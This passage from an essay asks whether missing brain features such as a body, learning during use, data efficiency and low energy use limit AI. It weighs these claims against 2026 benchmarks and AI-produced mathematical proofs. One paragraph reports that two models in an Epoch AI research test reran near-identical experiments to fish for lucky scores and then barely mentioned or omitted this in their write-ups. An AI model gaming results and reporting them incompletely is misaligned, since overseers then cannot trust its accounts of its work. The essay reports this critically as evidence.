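Flight is a single, well-chosen case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. Wilbur Wright might also have disputed Kokotajlo's account of it. In his letter to Chanute, Wright took the buzzard as proof of the "partial needlessness of motors" and argued that skill was the main thing lacking. Kokotajlo answers that much stronger engines would also have made control easier, by allowing crude designs with rotors. That is plausible, but people solved the control problem before anyone had engines that powerful.

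### A body and senses

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise in their workshop report that a body is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. One of their reasons is that the only agents everyone accepts as intelligent have bodies. This is a weak reason, since all those agents are also made of living cells. Their better reason is that an agent learns how its environment works by changing it and seeing what happens.

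Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that language models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they had no experience of the real world. They quoted Moravec's view that abstract thought is a recent trick that rests on much older skills of sensing and moving. They inferred that most of the work in building general AI is matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the step from there to human level would be considerably smaller. They proposed an embodied Turing test as a goal. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam in a way that nobody could distinguish from a real beaver's.

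AI became capable of abstract thought before it could match the abilities of a beaver. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard, and so almost certainly impossible for any fast algorithm. Another reduces the time needed to multiply large matrices. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code".

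In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the numbers that govern how primes are distributed. The computer-checked proof runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each solved an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem by proving that VP and VNP differ.

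These systems did mathematics at this level without having bodies. A defender of embodiment can reply that the models learned from human writing, which already contains much of what people learned through their bodies. That may well be true, but it would mean that a machine can get what it needs from people's experience.

The evidence on vision is more favourable to the embodiment view. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and to pass a set a model had to answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. Even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 85 per cent of the sets (0.99^16).

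The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try and passed 86 per cent of the sets on average. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers from all 18 models, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to help, as the results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon show:

| Sets passed by Gemini 4 Carbon | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
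|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 55% | 98% |
| Vision | 67% | 70% |

People were more accurate on visual questions than on mathematical ones, while the models did best at mathematics and worst at vision. The categories that people found hardest tended to be easiest for the models. This is roughly what we would expect from Moravec's view of old and new skills.

Results from three other benchmarks, all from November 2026, differ on the extent of the weakness. In *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether viewers can combine local cues into a whole, seven people averaged 66 per cent, while no model had a median score above about 8 per cent across the 12 types of task. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16 per cent of items in every run, though that figure excludes the newer GPT-6 Astra, which was added later. But *HumanVQA* (2026) found no such shared weakness.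 Of 518 questions that at least 85 per cent of people answered correctly, only two were too hard for nine or more of the eleven strongest models. The difference probably reflects how each team chose its questions, so models may share a weakness in a few kinds of perception rather than in sight generally.

The results of Kelly and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that the models simply lack an ability. If a model couldn't count overlapping objects at all, it should fail every variant of the question. For the top 12 models, most sets with any failures had them in only one variant, and the model solved the other three on every try. People who tried the original question in each set were right 91 per cent of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

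None of these tests shows that the models see poorly because they have no body. The cause could equally be how they convert images into numbers, or a shortage of training pictures with precise descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 74 per cent of the visual sets, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90 per cent. Both did this without a body, by answering questions about still pictures.

### Learning during use

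A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, which Byrnes considers a serious limit. According to Asterisk's summary of his view, language models will not scale to true general intelligence, and developers will eventually converge on something like the brain's method, in which a system continually updates its model of the world and uses it to plan. A new employee gets better at the job over months in ways that go beyond remembering facts, but a model with fixed weights can adapt only by using what fits in its input and its notes.

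On this view, models should do worst on long projects that require them to build up skill in something new, such as research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a careful test of how well models do research, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither model in the test had seen it.

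Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after allowing for the extra time it took. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, a practice Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

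This fits Byrnes's view, but it also fits other explanations. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that already knew the human method from their training, and they still failed to match it, so a lack of up-to-date knowledge was not the only problem. The models were also poor at carrying out ideas and reporting honestly on them, and a system that kept learning would not necessarily do either better.

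Another explanation is that training works best where a program can check the answer. Programs can check mathematical proofs, but judging a research project often takes expensive experiments. This would explain the contrast between the proofs and Epoch's result without reference to the brain.

Models with fixed weights are also taking on more research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models averaged 65 per cent on a set of Epoch's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt by one of Epoch's researchers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared people using Opus 4.6 with people using the newer Fable 5 to speed up a training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*,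 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had begun to improve about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution to research.

Fixed weights have not kept models from being useful in research, but it is still unknown whether they prevent a model from running a long project alone. Continual learning isn't enough by itself for human-level intelligence. Monty, for example, can learn new objects with little forgetting but has no language.

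### Learning from little data

LeCun has often used driving as an example. The bioethics news site Genethique reports that, while he was Facebook's chief AI scientist, he said a person learns to drive in about twenty hours, while a machine would need hundreds or thousands of hours and would cause thousands of accidents while learning. He called this gap the real obstacle to self-driving cars.

The gap is real, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Their makers did not find a way to train a car in twenty hours. They used enormous amounts of recorded and simulated driving, maps and extra sensors. They could also copy the result, which brains cannot do. Suppose a company needs 1,000 hours of driving to train one system and then installs it in a million cars:

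1,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000 cars = 3.6 seconds per car

A million people at 20 hours each would need 20 million hours of practice. The machine learns far more slowly than a person, but the whole fleet needs much less practice than a million people would.

Copying works less well when the task keeps changing or examples are hard to get. Kokotajlo used this to sketch an argument from data efficiency that he considers good. Plenty of data exists for call-centre work, but a transformative AI would have to run companies, lead armies or design new chips. If it learned slowly from experience, the world would have changed by the time it was competent, and it would have made many serious mistakes. Engineers have also tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people. This meets his two requirements, a reason the task needs the feature and a reason engineers won't supply it soon.

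He was still not persuaded. He had not checked some of its claims, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally good case that flying machines would need a bird's energy efficiency. The proofs of 2026 weaken the argument as it applies to one kind of original work, because nobody could have trained a model on examples of an unknown proof. Models can apparently learn general skills from vast amounts of old data and use them on something new. Running a company or an army is harder because there is no proof checker to verify the decisions.

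### Low energy use

Zador and colleagues contrasted the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours that it took to train GPT-3. At about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, a brain could run on that for a long time:

1,000,000 kWh ÷ 175 kWh ≈ 5,700 years

They traced the difference partly to sparse spikes and partly to the loops in the brain's wiring, which they think handle sequences more efficiently than a transformer does. They called efficiency an important challenge but did not claim that an inefficient machine must be less intelligent.

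Energy use limits what a machine costs to run more than what it can compute. Aeroplanes use far more energy than birds but still fly. GPT-3 only had to be trained once, and the finished model could serve millions of people. Efficiency does limit what a machine can do when its power supply is small. Fellous and colleagues want AI that runs on glasses and phones, and a robot that drains its battery in twenty minutes can't do a day's work. Chips modelled on the brain may be worth building for those uses, though any other way of saving energy would work as well.

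### What Byrnes and LeCun think is missing

LeCun makes a more detailed case against relying on language models in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he describes three limits.

Most of the physical world is unpredictable in detail. A language model can give a probability for every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, typically around 100,000 tokens. Video has too many possible next frames to list. Even a black-and-white picture of 64 × 64 pixels has 2^4096 possible versions, a number with more than 1,200 digits. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract summary of the next frame instead. The law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature similarly leaves out the positions of individual molecules.

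His design, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains two networks together. One turns each input into a summary, and the other predicts the next summary from the current one. The main danger is that the first network gives every input the same summary, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. Training has to prevent this while still letting the first network discard details the second can't predict.

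LeCun says a pure language model is also limited in planning because it can't search through possible plans. He says his own design can, which lets it find a way to a goal even in an unfamiliar situation. The last limit is that companies can't train a model on every question people might ask, so it will sometimes fail badly on an unfamiliar version of a simple question.

Byrnes and LeCun both want a system that plans with a learned model of the world. Byrnes puts more weight on updating that model continually and on the steering subsystem that gives the system goals. Neither says that machines can never reach human level. LeCun has no doubt that they will, but he says current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning.

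Supporters of language models reply that a large enough model may store so much knowledge that it rarely needs to learn more, and may develop an internal model of the world without anyone designing one. They add that where this isn't enough, engineers can add components. LeCun acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, but says these are no longer pure language models. If so, his objection is to a design that companies can extend.

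Adding components has had mixed results in vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested models inside a loop that lets them work on a visual task in many steps. Across 387 tasks, cases in which a model misidentified an object or person fell from 181 to 147, but cases in which it mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely changed, from 102 to 101. Fixing some errors seems to require a better way of representing space, which is close to what LeCun is trying to build.

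The evidence from 2026 affects his three points differently. The new proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that models produce nonsense outside their training data, although Kelly and colleagues found that in 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. The weakness in vision fits his claim that pictures are harder to learn from than text, but the latest models have reduced it. His argument about planning is strongest for robots in unfamiliar places, and a mathematical proof is little evidence of how well a machine would plan there.

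LeCun's own record suggests some caution about experts' claims that a missing feature limits a machine. He had long argued that networks should learn by predicting their input, which is how language models learn, but he expected this to succeed with video and was surprised that it worked so well for text. Like Zador, who believed that language models needed grounding, he understood the machines well but misjudged which missing feature mattered.

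### When such an argument is worth believing

An argument that a missing brain feature limits a machine has to explain why a machine without that feature must fail. Minsky and Papert did this in 1969 when they derived the perceptron's weakness from its own arithmetic. Theirs was a sound argument from a missing feature, but it didn't rely on evidence about the brain. The observation that people have bodies and are intelligent doesn't explain why a machine without a body must fail. LeCun's point about predicting pixels comes much closer to such an explanation, though the difficulty of one method doesn't rule out others.

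A claim that a missing brain feature limits a machine also needs a prediction made in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains about sceptics who say they will take AI seriously when it achieves some dramatic feat, then, when it does, say nobody ever doubted it could and name another. He recalls that twenty years ago even conservative colleagues would have treated an AI solution to one of the great prize problems in mathematics as a reason to panic. A useful prediction specifies the task, the kind of machine and a date, unlike "Language models will never truly understand". Supporters of scaling should have to do the same, since they too can keep saying indefinitely that a larger model will fix the problem.

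Finally, researchers have to isolate the feature by changing it and keeping everything else the same. The removal tests on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did this by changing only its brain-inspired part. A person and a language model differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate one feature. To test embodiment, researchers could train two copies of one network with the same amount of computation and video. One copy would choose its own actions in a simulated world, and the other would only watch recordings of those actions. If the first became much better at physical reasoning, acting on the world would matter. If both did equally well, the body would have been useful mainly for collecting data.

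To test whether learning during use matters, researchers could give two copies of a model the same unfamiliar project for a month, with the same notes, and update the weights of only one. Byrnes's view implies that the performance gap between them should widen as the project goes on.

Even a clear result would apply only to the kind of machine tested. Minsky and Papert's proof is still correct, but a network with one extra layer can do what their perceptron could not.
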